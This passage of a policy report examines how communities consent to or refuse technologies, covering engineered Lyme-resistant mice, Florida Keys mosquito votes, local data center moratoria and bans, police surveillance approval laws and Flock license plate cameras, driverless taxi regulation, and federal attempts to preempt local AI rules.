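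Town Meeting would leave out most summer residents and tourists, who multiply the islands' population by ten and can catch Lyme disease from the same ticks. On Martha's Vineyard, each of the six towns governs itself but mice cross town lines, so it is unclear what would happen if five towns accepted the mice and one refused.

Ten years after the first meetings, the researchers do not appear to have released any engineered mice. Buchthal, Chory and Hill (2026), in *Heritable immunization of mice against Lyme disease enables ecological disease prevention*, report that they engineered ordinary laboratory mice to produce an antibody against the Lyme bacterium and that the trait lasted for several generations. The team is still working on the white-footed mouse, which is a different species. According to the Vineyard Gazette, a field test on a small remote island would come first, and a release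 on Martha's Vineyard is still years away. The Associated Press (2018) had reported that the project would not begin until 2024.

The long delay limits how much the early meetings can count as consent. Some of the people who raised their hands in 2016 will have moved away, and others may feel differently about a real mouse than about a proposal. The researchers had held more than ten public meetings by September 2025. A vote at Town Meeting just before a release would let residents decide on the finished animal. Residents might also be able to reverse a release, since Buchthal and colleagues think an island community could trap the engineered mice and bring back wild ones.

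### The Florida Keys votes

Voters in the Florida Keys faced a more immediate choice in 2016, because the engineered animal already existed. The British company Oxitec had developed male mosquitoes whose offspring die before adulthood, so releasing them should reduce the numbers of a species that carries dengue and Zika. The local mosquito control district planned a trial in Key Haven, a small suburb, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it in August. Many residents objected. According to the O'Neill Institute's *Genetically Modified Mosquitoes*, the district responded by holding two nonbinding votes that November, one in Key Haven and one across Monroe County.

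About 65 percent of voters in Key Haven opposed the trial, while about 58 percent in the county supported it. Both groups had a reasonable claim to decide, because the company would release the insects around Key Haven's homes and the whole county stood to gain if the method worked. Most county voters could also support the trial knowing it would probably happen in someone else's neighborhood. Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward* puts the county vote at about 40,000, which implies a margin of roughly 6,000 that a single suburb had little chance of overturning.

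The choice of voting unit therefore decided which side won. The mosquito control board had made that choice without binding itself to either result. It voted 3 to 2 to approve a contract with Oxitec. Its chairman, Phil Goodman, told KFF Health News that he was very happy with the county's vote. He thought Key Haven's voters had received bad information, but he expected the board to find another site. Oxitec released a later version of its mosquito elsewhere in the Keys in 2021.

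A government could settle such a conflict by requiring a majority in both the county and the trial neighborhood. This would have protected Key Haven and still let the board look for a neighborhood that wanted the trial. It would also have given every neighborhood a veto, so the county might have voted for a trial that nobody would host. A government should choose its rule before the vote. Otherwise officials can wait for the results and rely on whichever electorate agreed with them.

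The Keys votes are weaker evidence of informed judgment than the Cambridge review. In April 2017 the same district began releasing sterile males from another company, MosquitoMate, on nearby Stock Island. Najjar and colleagues report no outcry. These mosquitoes had much the same effect on the wild population, but MosquitoMate had infected them with a bacterium instead of altering their genes. Key Haven's voters may have been reacting to genetic engineering more than to the risk of this trial. They may also have had good reasons that they could not express on a yes-or-no ballot. Unlike the Cambridge board, they could not question the company for weeks and then approve the trial with conditions.

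### People outside the community

Even when a voting unit is well chosen, the risk may reach people outside it. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee in 1976, asked why people were talking only about Cambridge. Visitors came to Harvard from everywhere, he said, so if an organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world". He meant to play down the danger to the city, but his remark also works as an objection to letting the city decide. Cambridge's council could accept a risk for its own residents, but it had not been elected by people in Somerville or Boston.

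Australia's experience with a rabbit virus shows how quickly a local test can affect other places. Najjar and colleagues recount that scientists were testing the virus on Wardang Island as a way to control wild rabbits when it escaped to the mainland in 1995 and spread across the continent. New Zealand refused an application to import the virus in 1996, but farmers smuggled it in the next year. Even if everyone on Wardang Island had agreed to the test, their agreement could not have covered the virus's spread to the mainland or New Zealand.

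The Mice Against Ticks team tried to keep the effects of its engineered mice within the area whose residents would decide. It told the islanders that, whatever they preferred, it would not build a gene drive that could spread without limit, because the drive would probably reach the mainland. Without a drive, the engineered trait should slowly fade on the islands, and a few mice that reached the mainland by boat would have little effect on the much larger population there. Developers cannot always contain a technology's effects like this, and doing so would be especially hard with an AI system that people can use from anywhere.

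A refusal can affect outsiders too. Buchthal and colleagues hope that a successful release on the islands would lead mainland towns to consider their own engineered mice, perhaps with a gene drive designed to stay within a town's borders. If Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard refuse the mice, people on the mainland could wait longer for a way to prevent Lyme disease, even though they had no vote on the islands' decision.

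## Local moratoria on data centers

Cambridge's council halted recombinant DNA research for six months so that a board of residents could study it. Many American towns and counties now similarly pause data centers, usually for a few months to a year, to write rules they lacked when the first developer arrived.

### Eagan's one-year pause

The city council of Eagan, Minnesota, a suburb of Minneapolis and St. Paul, voted unanimously on February 17, 2026, to adopt the state's first data center moratorium. According to the city's account of the meeting, Mayor Mike Maguire said the size and scope of the newest data centers "are giving the Council pause."

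A town has only the power over land that its state gives it. States have broad authority, known as the police power, to protect public health, safety and welfare, and every state has passed laws that give local governments part of it for zoning. States differ on whether this zoning power allows a moratorium, a temporary stop on issuing permits. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of the law in all fifty states, found 13 with statutes that expressly allow one.

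Minnesota's statute on interim ordinances (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *ADOPT, AMEND COMPREHENSIVE PLAN; INTERIM ORDINANCE*) lets a city prohibit any use of land for up to a year, but only if the city has begun or authorized a study, or has held or scheduled a hearing on changing its plan or zoning rules. A city council therefore can't impose a moratorium simply because it dislikes a project.

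The statute requires a public hearing before the pause only when the pause affects livestock farming or housing, so Eagan could vote on data centers at an ordinary meeting. MPR News' *Eagan places 1-year pause on new data center developments* (2026) reports that residents did speak there about energy and water. Giving little notice helps the city, because a developer who hears of a pause weeks ahead can hurry to file an application, but it is hard on a company that learns of the pause only once it is in force. Some councils hold a hearing first. Minutes of the Logan Municipal Council (2026) in Utah record one on a proposed 180-day pause, at which the chair asked people to discuss only the pause and not the rules that might follow.

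A council must also put its reasons in writing. Courts look for findings that the existing rules leave a gap, that building in the meantime could harm the public, and that a temporary halt would give officials time to act. The City of Elko New Market, which used the same Minnesota statute, found an "emergent and immediate need to study data center uses". Judges usually defer to such findings and ask only whether a reasonable council could have reached them. Many councils still draft carelessly. Bommarito examined 348 moratorium texts, some of them about energy projects, and found that 59 percent did not define the use they were stopping. Only about one in five contained detailed findings.

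According to the city, Eagan's pause stops any new data center that would be within 500 feet of homes or use more than 20 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 16,000 American households. MPR News reports that the pause covers only projects that meet both conditions, which would allow a 200-megawatt complex 600 feet from the nearest house. The city's version is more likely to be right. It matches FOX 9's *Minnesota's first-ever ban on data center, crypto operations approved*, which adds that the pause also covers cryptocurrency mining. Four data centers that Eagan had already approved can continue. The two newest are designed for 12 and 5 megawatts, so new data centers of similar size could still be built more than 500 feet from homes.

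The pause ends on February 17, 2027, unless the council lifts it earlier. Extending it would be difficult because the city would have to hold a hearing between January 18 and February 2 and give a reason that the statute allows, such as waiting for another agency to finish a legally required review. Wanting more time to study is not a valid reason. The Navajo Nation's moratorium has no end date, so it has never needed an extension.

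During the pause, city staff are studying infrastructure, energy, water, noise, design standards and zoning. They will recommend "reasonable restrictions on the operation of data centers", so the council has mostly asked how Eagan should host large data centers rather than whether it should. If the council adopts no new rules before the pause ends, developers can again file under the old ones.

### From a pause to a lasting rule

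Groton, Connecticut, turned its moratorium into a standing limit. A developer could have waited for the moratorium to end, but now has to persuade the town to change its rules. The Rockefeller Institute, a policy research center in New York State, lists Groton among the communities that have enacted moratoria or bans.

Other places have gone further and banned data centers permanently. The National League of Cities, which represents local governments, lists permanent bans in Marshall County, Indiana; St. Charles, Missouri; and Monterey Park, California. Monterey Park's voters approved theirs by 10,321 to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Only another public vote can reverse it, so a future council could not accept even a very good offer on its own.

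A more common result is a new set of conditions. The League counted at least 28 cities and counties that had passed ordinances on data centers, including changes to zoning. In November 2026, voters in Grove City, Ohio, decided that any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts or use more than 500,000 gallons of water a day needs their approval. This is closer to continuing consent than a ban is, because residents can look at each project and its terms. It also means a campaign for every large project, and developers can probably afford more campaigning than their opponents.

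### Counting moratoria and votes

Nobody has a complete list of the pauses. Bommarito found at least 222 moratoria in 30 states by April 2026. Most are for data centers, but the count also includes pauses on solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage. The National League of Cities' tracker listed only 76 local governments in August. It covers only data centers, but also includes permanent bans and failed attempts, such as those in Cheyenne, Wyoming, and Gardner, Kansas.

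The League's number is almost certainly too low. By April, Bommarito had found 34 communities in Michigan with data center moratoria. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* cites a Georgia Tech tracker that lists almost 40 in Georgia. Together, those two states nearly match the League's national total. Local decisions are scattered through the minutes of thousands of councils, and some pauses last only 60 or 100 days, so one list can miss a pause that another still counts after it has expired.

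The growth in moratoria is clearer than their total number. Of the 213 moratoria with a recorded date in Bommarito's inventory, 59 are from 2025 and 130 are from the first four months of 2026. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

On November 3, 2026, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and supporters of limits won 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). Voters passed 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of certain developments. Supporters of limits had also won all six local votes held earlier in the year.

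These results are less representative of the average American town than the score suggests, because places where residents are content with a data center are less likely to vote on one. Nine of the measures were also nonbinding. Voters approved 17 full or partial bans but only three moratoria, all in Maine and each lasting six months. A ban adopted this way skips the study period that a moratorium is mainly meant to provide.

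### New York's bill and the governor's order

New York State has taken two steps, and only one is in force. On June 4, 2026, the legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). According to a New York State Senate summary, the act would stop new permits for one year for data centers with a peak load above 20 megawatts. After that, the state could not approve a permit without a public hearing in the local community.

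The act also calls for a statewide report on data centers' energy and water use. According to the Rockefeller Institute, the final report would come no sooner than 18 months after the act became law. The pause would therefore end at least six months before the research was complete.

Instead of signing the act, Governor Kathy Hochul issued Executive Order No. 62 on July 14. The law firm Linklaters describes the order as a one-year pause on state environmental permits for data centers that use, or could use, 50 megawatts or more. Another firm, DLA Piper (2026), writes that the state's environmental agency will hold certain permit applications until a second department submits a final environmental impact statement. These two descriptions don't make clear whether the pause would still end after a year if that statement is late.

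The order is narrower than the act. A 30-megawatt data center would fall under the act's pause but not under the governor's. An executive order is also easier to undo, because a governor can withdraw it without the legislature's approval. As of December 3, the act had not yet reached Hochul's desk, and many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign it, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

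Neither measure would affect DataBank's planned 15-megawatt expansion in Orangetown, north of New York City. The Rockland County Business Journal reports that the town's planning board voted unanimously to require a deeper environmental review of the project after months of public outcry. State thresholds are designed for the electricity grid, so they can leave out buildings that don't matter to the grid but are large for the people next door.

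Maine nearly became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers. Its legislature passed one that covered data centers above 20 megawatts and would have lasted until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026. Mills supported a temporary moratorium and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former mill in the town of Jay. The Rockefeller Institute counted 14 states that had considered a moratorium by June.

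### Lawsuits and states that forbid pauses

Eagan Capital, a data center owner, sued the city of Eagan four months into its moratorium. The company argues that only the state's Public Utilities Commission may regulate electricity demand, so a city cannot set a limit in megawatts. It is seeking $50,000 in damages. The city told MPR News that it had denied the company a permit after staff found that the company had installed and started cooling units without the required permits (*Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium*, 2026).

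The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet. Eagan can reasonably reply that it uses megawatts to measure a data center's size, as other towns use floor area, and that it isn't telling a utility whom to serve or what to charge. A city could avoid the argument by using floor area instead. Mattoon, Illinois's moratorium covers data centers larger than 21,780 square feet, including those up to 1.5 miles beyond the city limits, where it also has zoning authority (City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026)).

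Developers can also claim that a pause takes their property. The Fifth Amendment requires governments to pay for property they take, and a rule that leaves land useless can count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners sought compensation because an agency had stopped them from building near Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan. The Supreme Court held that a temporary ban is not automatically a taking. Judges have to weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the nature of the government's action.

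Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* advises towns to lower their legal risk by keeping pauses short, letting applications already filed go ahead, and granting waivers for hardship. In Bommarito's sample, however, 77 percent of the texts contained no exemptions. Bommarito finds that courts most often uphold pauses of six months to a year, but Harvey County, Kansas, adopted one in January 2026 that runs until the end of 2028, longer than the Lake Tahoe pause.

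Some local governments withdraw a moratorium before a court rules on it. Hill County, Texas, rescinded its moratorium in June 2026, about a week after a developer with contracts to buy more than 800 acres filed a federal suit arguing that the county had exceeded its powers. The Texas Tribune (2026) notes that Texas cities have zoning authority but counties typically cannot block development, so the county's position was probably weak. Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota, approved a one-year moratorium even though the developer there had threatened to sue. Many residents said they were willing to spend taxpayers' money on legal fees (MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights approves one-year moratorium on data centers* (2026)).

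In Pennsylvania and Virginia, courts have held that local governments have no power to impose a moratorium. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, concluded that it could not lawfully stop taking applications, so it changed its zoning instead. Developers there could previously build data centers by right, meaning that the county had to approve any plan that met its rules. Now each data center needs a special exception. Changing the zoning took longer than a moratorium would have, and developers could keep applying under the old rules in the meantime, but the new requirement doesn't expire.

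West Virginia went further in 2025 with a law that blocks local ordinances that "limit, in any way" the creation or operation of what the state calls a high impact data center project. A town there can't pause such a project or do what Loudoun did. New Hampshire has considered a milder limit on local control, even though its statutes expressly allow moratoria and a bill there would pause data centers statewide for a year. A pending bill in Pennsylvania would instead authorize municipalities to prohibit data centers.

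Supporters of preemption can argue that a state needs somewhere to put facilities that most towns don't want. That argument has some force for power lines and landfills, which the state's own residents depend on. It is weaker for a data center, whose customers may live anywhere. A state could still decide it wants the investment, but it would then be deciding for the town where the data center is built.

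### What the pauses have achieved

There is stronger evidence that moratoria lead to new rules than that they lead to better ones. Most are less than a year old, and many councils have not finished their studies. Some cities have obtained good terms. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits from one developer, along with targets for hiring and wages. But a city that controls zoning can bargain over one project without stopping all the others, so the agreement is better evidence that the power to refuse a project helps cities get good terms than that moratoria do.

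Developers have also withdrawn projects. In St. Charles, Missouri, a developer withdrew a large proposal in August 2025, just as the city council was preparing the moratorium that preceded its permanent ban. Public anger may have been enough to cause both. Bommarito cites an estimate that $64 billion worth of data center projects had been blocked or delayed by early 2025. Most of the moratoria with known dates came later, so local opposition was evidently blocking or delaying projects before many towns had a moratorium.

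A project withdrawn from one place may reappear in another. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put gas turbines for its second data center in Memphis, Tennessee, just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. It later announced a data center in Southaven too, and residents there have complained about the turbines' noise. Memphis still hosts xAI, so this isn't a clear case of a refusal pushing a company out. But it shows that a company can put part of a project under a different government by building it a short distance away, even though people on both sides of the border share the same air.

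The figures from Texas are more worrying. The Texas Tribune found that 12 percent of the state's data centers are in unincorporated areas, outside any city, and that almost half of the planned ones would be. Cheaper land and the greater availability of large sites may fully explain the shift, but it still moves data centers to places where local governments have the least power to refuse them.

### Power, water and noise

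Opponents of moratoria say that a town that refuses a data center only shifts the burden to another, perhaps poorer, town, because the demand for computing stays the same. Business groups told Newsday that New York's pause could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, thinks local communities are the best judges of the tradeoffs, but she argues that policymakers should address growing demand on the grid as a whole rather than single out data centers.

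Residents base their case on how a data center affects the people near it. In Massena, New York, a developer has proposed three buildings that would use 635 megawatts and have 316 diesel generators. In the town of Tonawanda, near Buffalo, hundreds of people came to a meeting about a 300-megawatt project on the site of a former coke plant. One attendee compared the project to Love Canal, the nearby neighborhood where developers built homes over toxic waste in the 1950s. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connected the results of the November votes to a fight that Black environmental organizers had waged for years. Communities that have lived with polluters have good reason to doubt a developer's assurances.

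How much a moratorium protects a town depends on the kind of harm. Noise and diesel exhaust are worst near the data center, so a town that keeps it several miles away avoids most of both. The town's water supply may still be affected, because a data center in a neighboring town may draw on the same river or aquifer.

The complaint that data centers shift costs onto residents is strongest for electricity, but a local pause protects residents least from those costs. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that rising bills were among voters' main concerns in November. Because towns share a grid, a utility that has to build new plants and lines for a data center may also charge customers in a town ten miles away that refused it. The better remedy is a state rule about who pays. New York's act would direct regulators to create separate electricity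 and water rates for large data centers, according to the law firm Hodgson Russ. When Hochul signed her order, she said progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*).

Moving a data center can be fair to the place that gets it. A town with an empty industrial site may want the tax revenue and accept the noise in exchange. The move is unfair when the second town had no real chance to refuse, because state law forbade it, the town could not afford a lawsuit, or nobody told residents until the deal was done. A moratorium in the first town doesn't create those weaknesses, although it may expose them.

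Towns have reacted by copying one another. Inver Grove Heights approved its pause four months after neighboring Eagan, and a resident who spoke in favor named five other Minnesota cities where, he said, nobody wanted data centers. St. Lawrence County, New York, declined to pass its own moratorium but urged all its municipalities to consider one. If a whole region refuses, a developer can no longer pit neighboring towns against each other, though it can still go to another region. A pause may also cover only part of a city. Minneapolis paused data centers for five months by a vote of 7 to 5 but exempted its downtown, and MPR News' *Minneapolis Downtown Council welcomes exemption for downtown in data center moratorium* (2026) reports that a downtown business group was pleased.

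### The building and the AI

A town adopts a moratorium under its power over land, so it can decide what people build but not which software they use. The Seminole Nation of Oklahoma, a government with broader powers, named generative AI itself in its moratorium. Such a clause would have little effect in an ordinary zoning ordinance. A town that wanted to limit how its police or schools use AI would need a different kind of rule, and a state might preempt that one too.

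Enough refusals could in theory slow AI everywhere by making computing scarcer and more expensive, but so far there seem to be too few. The $64 billion in blocked or delayed projects is about 6 percent of the more than $1 trillion that companies have committed to data centers, according to Bommarito, and the delayed projects may still go ahead. In May 2026, New York alone had pending requests to connect nearly 12 gigawatts to its grid, nearly 600 times Eagan's 20-megawatt limit. If local refusals did slow AI, that would be a side effect of votes about noise, water and electric bills, and few of the voters would have considered whether they wanted AI to develop more slowly.

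Refusing data centers does not change most residents' contact with AI. Someone in Monterey Park who voted for the ban can ask a chatbot for advice the same evening, using a computer in another county or state. The city's police could search camera footage with AI that runs on rented machines elsewhere. A bookkeeper there could lose her job to software even if nothing new is built in the city. Eagan's announcement of its moratorium begins with the country's growing demand for "ever more AI", and some of that demand comes from Eagan residents.

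## Local votes on police surveillance and driverless cars

A city council can limit its police department's use of AI, because it can decide what the department buys. In 2026 many American cities gave up AI cameras that read license plates, some because the council voted to and others because the police chief had lost confidence in them. Councils usually have much less power over driverless taxis, which private companies run on public streets.

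### Approval before purchase

Councils normally influence police equipment through the budget, but police can bypass them by using outside money. ACLU of Massachusetts' *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)* reports that police departments have received billions of dollars in federal anti-terrorism grants since 2001 and have spent hundreds of millions of that on surveillance equipment, usually without public debate. In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organization, began promoting local laws that require public debate before such purchases. It calls them Community Control Over Police Surveillance laws.

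Under a typical ordinance, a department that wants a surveillance tool first publishes two documents. An impact report explains what the tool does, what it costs and whom it might harm. A use policy sets out who may use the tool, for what purposes, and how long they may keep the data. The council then holds a hearing and votes. If the council approves the tool, the department must report on its use every year. NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by criminal defense lawyers, finds that almost all of these laws require approval by an elected body. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, examined policies in 14 localities. All require annual reports, and all but one let the council or a separate body reject a purchase.

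Some ordinances also tell the council how to decide. EFF, a digital rights group that supports these laws, praises Oakland, California, for making clear that approval is not the default. Oakland's council may approve a tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects privacy and civil rights, and that no alternative could achieve the same goal at a lower cost. The police therefore have to justify each tool, much as researchers had to convince Cambridge's review board that their DNA experiments were safe.

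There seems to be no count of how often councils refuse. One hint is that San Diego's council withdrew permission for two technologies in its 2026 review and renewed it for dozens of others. Even if refusals are rare, that wouldn't prove that councils approve whatever the police want, because departments may drop or change proposals they expect to lose. But a council that renews dozens of tools at one meeting is very unlikely to have studied each one, so its approval is weak evidence that residents would agree if they knew the details.

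The police can also influence whether a city adopts an ordinance at all. In a separate analysis, Lawfare found that proposals in Ann Arbor, Hartford, St. Louis and Miami Beach never reached the mayor, and that the police had spoken against all four from the start. After four years, St. Louis council members still would not proceed without the police chief's support, even though the ordinance was meant to let the community overrule the police.

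### San Francisco's ban and the 2024 ballot measure

In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, which serves as its city council, voted 8 to 1 for an ordinance of this kind. The ordinance also made San Francisco the first large American city to ban its departments from using facial recognition, software that identifies people by comparing their faces with a database of photographs. The ban did not apply to shops, private citizens or federal agencies.

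San Francisco's ban covered information obtained through facial recognition, so an officer could not lawfully have another agency run a search. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's police had nonetheless made at least five such requests since the ban. The city had no power to stop surrounding agencies from owning the software.

In March 2024, about 54 percent of San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed had put on the ballot. The facial recognition ban stayed in the city's code, but the measure made it easier for police to install cameras and fly drones. Police also no longer need approval from the Board of Supervisors before they start using a new surveillance tool. They have a year to send the board a policy for it, and can then keep using the tool unless the board passes an ordinance rejecting the policy.

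Under Proposition E, police can keep using a tool if the board does nothing, whereas the 2019 law required the board to approve it first. By the time supervisors consider a tool, officers may have spent a year building cases with it, so rejecting it would mean taking away something the police already rely on.

Proposition E has at least as good a claim to collective consent as the ban did, because voters passed it themselves. But they had to vote yes or no on a package that also loosened the rules on car chases and reduced police paperwork. Someone who wanted more car chases and less surveillance couldn't vote for that combination, so we can't tell from the result how many residents wanted the new surveillance rules.

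### License plate cameras

Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars. Its AI reads the license plates and records details such as make, model and color. Police can search these records, and a large part of what they pay for is access to a national network of other communities' cameras. Flock told Axios that it has more than 120,000 cameras nationwide (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026).

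Police value the cameras for finding stolen cars and suspects. Michigan Public (2026) reports that after the December 2025 shooting at Brown University, the cameras helped police find the suspect's body at a storage facility in another state.

San Diego has had a contract for Flock cameras since 2023. Its surveillance law, the Trust Ordinance, requires the council to review each technology every year, and in 2025 the council decided to keep the cameras. On November 16, 2026, it voted unanimously to stop the police from using them. According to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), residents had complained for months, and one council member withdrew his support in October. Two more did so after learning that police had used the cameras to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship.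 All three had voted for the cameras the year before, and their switch gave opponents enough votes to override a veto. The mayor then announced that he would not veto the decision.

The police replied that they had tracked the officer as part of an internal investigation, which their policy allowed. They had used the cameras in six such investigations. If the department is right about the policy, the council had authorized a system that could be used in a way some of its members found unacceptable once they saw it. This problem had not come to light in the impact report or hearing, but the annual review gave the council a regular chance to correct it. Without that review, opponents would have had to wait for the contract to expire or find enough votes to reopen the question.

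### How many cities have dropped Flock

TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports the highest count, 214 cities and counties that dropped Flock between 2021 and late August 2026, including 165 in 2026 and 90 in August alone. The figures come from Secure Justice, an Oakland group that opposes surveillance, whose *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and contracts that communities let expire, as well as early cancellations. Other counts are much lower. In August, Stateline's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026) put the year's number at more than 50. Curl's *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (2026) cites an ACLU count of more than 55 in the twelve months to July.

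Flock told reporters that new city contracts had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026, but it would not say how many new customers it had. If Flock was counting the same 165 losses, it would have gained about 1,650 communities in eight months, a third of the 5,000 or more that it says use its products, but it may have been counting fewer losses. The 214 withdrawals equal about 4 percent of the communities that use Flock, so most communities with the cameras are keeping them.

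Some withdrawals followed a public decision. The city council in Fort Wayne, Indiana, voted 8 to 0 in August to stop using the cameras after weeks of study and public comment (Green, 2026, *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract*). In other places the police decided. The Los Angeles Police Department let its agreement for 138 cameras expire in July, saying it wanted clearer terms on privacy, data ownership and outside access before it continued (Biometric Update, *LAPD’s withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight*). The Institute for Justice (2026), a legal group that keeps its own list, records that the police chief of Arvada, Colorado, ended the program there to maintain public trust. Maries County, Missouri, canceled after Flock's representatives missed a meeting with county officials. A police chief who can end a program without a vote may also be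 able to restart it the same way.

A city can be divided over who decides, as Denver was. The Record's *Cities reverse course on automated license plate reader cameras* describes residents and council members fighting Mayor Mike Johnston's plan to keep using Flock's cameras. One council member worried that police in Texas could use Denver's data to track women who came to Colorado for abortions.

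### Data that leaves the city

That worry about outside access comes up repeatedly. Cities also cite the cost of the cameras and cases of officers looking up people for personal reasons, but data sharing bears most directly on what a city agreed to. In February 2026, Mountain View, California, turned off its 30 cameras after learning that outside agencies had been able to search its data without permission, The Record reported in *California city turns off Flock cameras after company shared data without authorization*. Berkeley's police accountability board found that a statewide search feature had been on for 29 of the 30 cameras since their installation, and that more than 250 California agencies had made about 600,000 unauthorized searches through it (Berkeley PAB, 2026). Mountain View's council ended the contract three weeks later.

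Berkeley police also discovered in 2025 that outside agencies had searched their camera data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of two federal immigration agencies. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* reports that CBP, the border agency, regularly searched cameras across the country, and that one police department did not know it was sharing data with the agency. Flock said it had paused its federal pilot programs. It also says cities control their own sharing settings, but cities can make little use of that control if they don't know what the settings are.

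As with the Havasupai blood samples, the problem was how the data was used later. Mountain View had consented to cameras for its own police, but other agencies used the data for their own purposes.

Turning off a city's cameras stops new recordings on its streets, but its residents can still be recorded elsewhere. A San Diego resident who drives through a town with Flock cameras leaves a record there, which police elsewhere may be able to search. A city's withdrawal therefore protects visitors driving through it better than it protects residents who commute elsewhere. Flock also sells to private customers, so a shopping center could keep its cameras after the city has removed its own. Police who have lost access could also ask a neighboring department to look up a car, as San Francisco officers did with faces, though nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

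Many withdrawals together could do more. Brian Hofer, who runs Secure Justice, points out that each one leaves police elsewhere with fewer cameras to search, which makes the network less useful to the remaining cities. The cancellations may already have improved the terms for those cities. In August Flock began recommending that police keep data for seven days instead of 30, and it added tools for restricting who can search the data. But the seven-day limit is only a recommendation, so police departments can presumably keep data for longer.

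Cities also disagree about whether the company or the technology is at fault. Mountain View's police chief said he had lost confidence in "this particular vendor", which leaves open the possibility of hiring another. Albany, a small city near Berkeley, went further in September, when its council rejected a contract with Motorola for fewer cameras, partly over fears about immigration enforcement (Aleksey, 2026, *Flock is out*). A different company might offer better settings, but it would still record where people drive.

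A camera can also gain new functions after a council approves it. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told reporters that police can now search Flock's cameras for keywords and people. He added that the Border Patrol uses AI to look for "suspicious" driving patterns in plate reader data. A council that approved a plate reader in 2023 may never have considered either use. An approval law can address this by treating a major new function as a new technology that needs its own vote. Otherwise the council may not learn of the function until an annual report, and the police may leave it out.

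### Driverless taxis

California gives its cities far less say over driverless cars. The state's motor vehicle department permits companies to put the cars on the road, and its Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may charge passengers. In August 2023 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise run paid taxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. City officials had objected because the cars had stopped in front of buses and got in the way of firefighters. The commission heard their objections but approved the service without the city's consent.

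That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her about 20 feet. The state motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits within weeks. The state could act quickly when it chose to, but the city had to rely on the state to make that choice.

The case for state control is reasonable. California has more than 480 cities, and it would be impractical for a driverless taxi to follow different safety rules in each one. This argument is strong for rules about brakes and software, but weaker for rules about where the cars may stop or how they must behave at a fire, since local officials know the streets and run the fire department. A state could set the safety standards and leave those local rules to cities.

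San Diego's council asked for more than that. On September 14, 2026, it unanimously passed a resolution urging the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) notes that the cars had recently made news for impeding emergency crews. Two months later the same council ended the Flock program by its own vote, which it could do because the city was Flock's customer. It had no contract with Waymo to cancel, since Waymo sells rides to individuals and gets its permits from the state.

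Minneapolis got further when its council passed an ordinance that would have required a person in every autonomous vehicle while it was operating, according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026). The ordinance would have allowed the vehicles but removed much of the financial reason for running them, since a company would still need someone in each car. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. The council failed to override him on October 15, and supporters said they would try again (MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026)).

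A majority of the Minneapolis council wanted the restriction, but not enough members to override a veto. Opponents of Flock in San Diego had also sought a veto-proof majority, and they got one only after three members changed their minds. When a mayor with a veto favors a technology, the people who want to limit it need more than a simple majority.

### Federal attempts to override state and local rules

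A city's powers come from its state, which can take them away, as West Virginia did with local limits on data centers. Congress can override both. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws that regulate AI, as part of a large budget bill. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee then rewrote the ban as a condition that states would have to meet to get certain federal broadband funds. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

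The House version of the ban covered local governments as well as states. A council could probably still have declined to buy a camera, because declining a purchase is not regulation. A local rule for private companies that use AI would have been much easier to challenge. The Senate's vote left cities with whatever powers their states had given them.

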